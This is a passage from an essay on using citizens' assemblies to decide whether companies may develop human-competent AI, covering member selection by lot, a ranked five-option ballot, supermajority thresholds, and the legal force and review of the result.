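The words "if anything" partly address Lovely's point, because they let people say that they want nothing from AI. But the chatbots would mainly reach people who already use them, so those who refuse to use AI would be the least likely to be asked. Landemore also acknowledges a problem with having AI summarise the answers. *The Economist* compared 25 leading models with surveys from 88 countries and found that some models were more secular or more individualistic than any society on Earth. A summary by such a model could subtly skew the account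 of world opinion in the same direction.

She accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, but points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women and later generations corrected them. This precedent is reassuring only if there is time for corrections. Women in many democracies waited more than a century for the vote, but the reason for starting with chatbots is that the world may have only a few years.

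As with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, governments and campaigners could cite the result, but no court could directly enforce it. Landemore would put pressure on those who refuse to take part by excluding them from joint safety research and favourable access to chips. That could work on a small country that needs chips, but it would have much less effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced ones.

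Some critics object to choosing decision-makers by lot. The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?* reviews Landemore's book, which proposes replacing elected politicians altogether, and concludes that her plan would rescue democracy by "wringing the democracy out of it". People who are not drawn have no vote and cannot remove those who are. This is a serious problem for a body that makes laws, but a smaller one for an assembly that considers one question and then dissolves. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers should pay more attention to lasting publics than to temporary panels. An assembly's verdict will achieve little if no party, union or movement takes it up.

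Some institutions for public deliberation already exist, though none of them can stop an AI training run. Tech Policy Press reports that organisers launched a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly in New York in September 2024 with support from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others. A campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI aims to make such assemblies a regular part of international talks.

### The question and the people for a national assembly

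A national legislature can stop a developer from building human-competent AI. To decide whether to allow it, the legislature of a country with several frontier developers could pass a law that sets up a citizens' assembly, fixes the procedure and states beforehand what will follow from the result.

The question put to a citizens' assembly needs to be open. Slugger O'Toole's *What a genuine citizens' assembly needs* (2026) makes this point about a defeated Irish bill, which would have created an assembly to plan for a united Ireland and so assumed there would be one. An assembly on "preparing for" or "preventing" human-competent AI would have the same fault. A fairer question would be: "Should the law allow companies to develop AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as a capable person, and if so, on what conditions?"

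Members of a deliberating group could agree on whether to build "human-competent AI" while imagining different machines, because the term is loosely defined. The organisers could describe several systems, such as one that only answers questions and one that can run a business by itself, and let members answer separately for each.

To select members, the organisers could write to 30,000 people chosen at random. If 5% volunteered, a second lottery would choose 150 members from those 1,500. Volunteers will not be typical of the population. If 60% of people worried about AI, and they were twice as likely as the rest to volunteer, three-quarters of the volunteers would be worried. The second lottery should therefore match the population's attitude to AI as well as its age, sex, education and region. Climate Assembly UK did this with attitudes to climate change. Members would also need pay and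 childcare, or people with demanding jobs and young children would drop out.

Even so, matching corrects only for traits that the organisers measure. People who distrust all public bodies will mostly ignore the letter, and they may have distinctive views on AI. A whole group might also boycott the assembly, as Slugger O'Toole suggests unionists would have done in Ireland. People in other countries would also be missing, although they would share the danger. The organisers could invite a smaller panel of foreigners to give evidence, but a national legislature probably could not give them votes.

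### The evidence and the ballot

Members could meet for eight weekends. Supporters and opponents of development would each choose a third of the witnesses, and members would choose the rest, much as the Danish panels did. The law would require developers to hand over their internal test results, because members would otherwise have to judge developers by what the developers chose to publish.

Specialists should describe the risk, and the assembly should decide how much of it is acceptable and what people should refuse to give up. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are poorly suited to investigating a technical failure, which takes speed and specialised knowledge and may involve details that could be dangerous to share. The same concern about secrecy applies here, so members need to know if a model can help someone make a virus, but they don't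 need to know how.

Witnesses would disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe, and members would have no reliable way to choose between their estimates. This is the weakest part of any such design. The organisers could ask members what they would recommend if the risk were 1%, 5% or 20%. A recommendation that stayed the same at all three levels would not depend on which witness was right.

The ballot would have five options, so that each of the main positions had a place on it:

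1. Companies may develop human-competent AI under existing law.
2. Companies may develop it once a public agency has confirmed that they have passed safety tests set out in law.
3. Companies may develop it only in forms that cannot act without a person's approval.
4. Nobody may develop it for the next two years.
5. Nobody may develop it unless the legislature repeals the ban.

Members should rank the options, because a vote for a single favourite can mislead, and rankings are a much better measure of what the assembly could accept. Suppose that 55 members preferred option 1, 50 preferred option 2, and 45 preferred option 5. Option 1 would win a vote for a single favourite, although 95 members wanted something stricter. If the supporters of options 1 and 5 all ranked option 2 second, option 2 would beat option 1 by 95 to 55 and option 5 by 105 to 45.

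A compromise can also win because it is vague. Option 2 would repeat the mistake of 2015 if nobody knew what the tests were, so the organisers would have to publish draft tests before the vote. Whoever drafts them will have a lot of influence, since very demanding tests would turn option 2 into a ban and weak ones would turn it into option 1. Members should also be able to add an option, since one that the organisers leave out cannot win.

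If the winning option allowed development, the legislature could require at least 100 of the 150 members to confirm it in a final vote, and otherwise impose the two-year delay. The higher threshold makes it less likely that the assembly would approve development only because of who happened to be selected. If the informed public were evenly divided, a simple majority of a random assembly would favour building about half the time, but the chance of selecting 100 or more supporters would be less than one in 30,000.

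That calculation assumes members are independent, but after eight weekends together they are not. The rule also lets 51 people block a technology that 99 want. Someone who thinks delay would lead to deaths would prefer the opposite rule, requiring 100 votes for a delay. No threshold is neutral, but the danger to other countries is a reason to make permission harder to reach than delay.

### The power of the result and the date for a review

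Most citizens' assemblies only advise. According to Internazionale's *Prove pratiche di democrazia* (2026), Belgium's German-speaking region has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019, and Brussels regularly brings together 45 citizens and 15 members of parliament, but elected politicians can often reject the proposals. Supporters there told the magazine that they see this as a strength because they want to give people a louder voice without dismantling the system.

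Political backing makes a large difference to what comes of a citizens' assembly. Slugger O'Toole compares the French climate convention, which President Macron called himself, with Climate Assembly UK, which parliamentary committees commissioned on about a tenth of the budget. By its count, France carried out roughly 58% of the convention's 149 proposals in full or in part. But "in part" covers a wide range, and when the French members met again in 2021 to judge the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

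After Ireland's citizens' assembly of 2016–17 recommended allowing abortion, the government held a referendum, and two-thirds of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. The referendum dealt with the complaint that 99 people chosen by lot had no right to decide for everyone, by giving everyone a vote.

For AI, the legislature could commit to voting on the assembly's recommendation within 90 days, and to holding a referendum if it wanted to reject the recommendation. In the United States, which has no national referendums, Congress could instead commit to publishing its reasons. Companies would also have to suspend their largest training runs while the assembly sat, as Harvard's biologists had to wait for the Cambridge board. Otherwise a developer could finish its system before the vote. However, a legislature can repeal its own promise, and is most likely to do so when a recommendation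 would cost powerful companies a great deal. A president who opposed any restraint could also veto the law that set up the assembly.

The decision should expire after two years unless a new assembly renews it. An assembly that meets early has little information, and its conclusions can become outdated. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement* describes a hypothetical world assembly on the climate in the early 1970s that decided air pollution mattered most and global warming was a problem for later. Treating that conclusion as final would have made people slower to act once the evidence changed. The law could also require an earlier review after a serious accident, or if scientists found a reliable way to check a model for hidden goals.

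AI can change a lot in the two years before a review, and companies can time their lobbying to a known date. The review also protects people much better if the first assembly chose to delay development than if it chose to allow it. A new assembly can quickly end a delay, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already copied. Before voting to allow development, members would need to know which parts of that decision a later assembly could undo.
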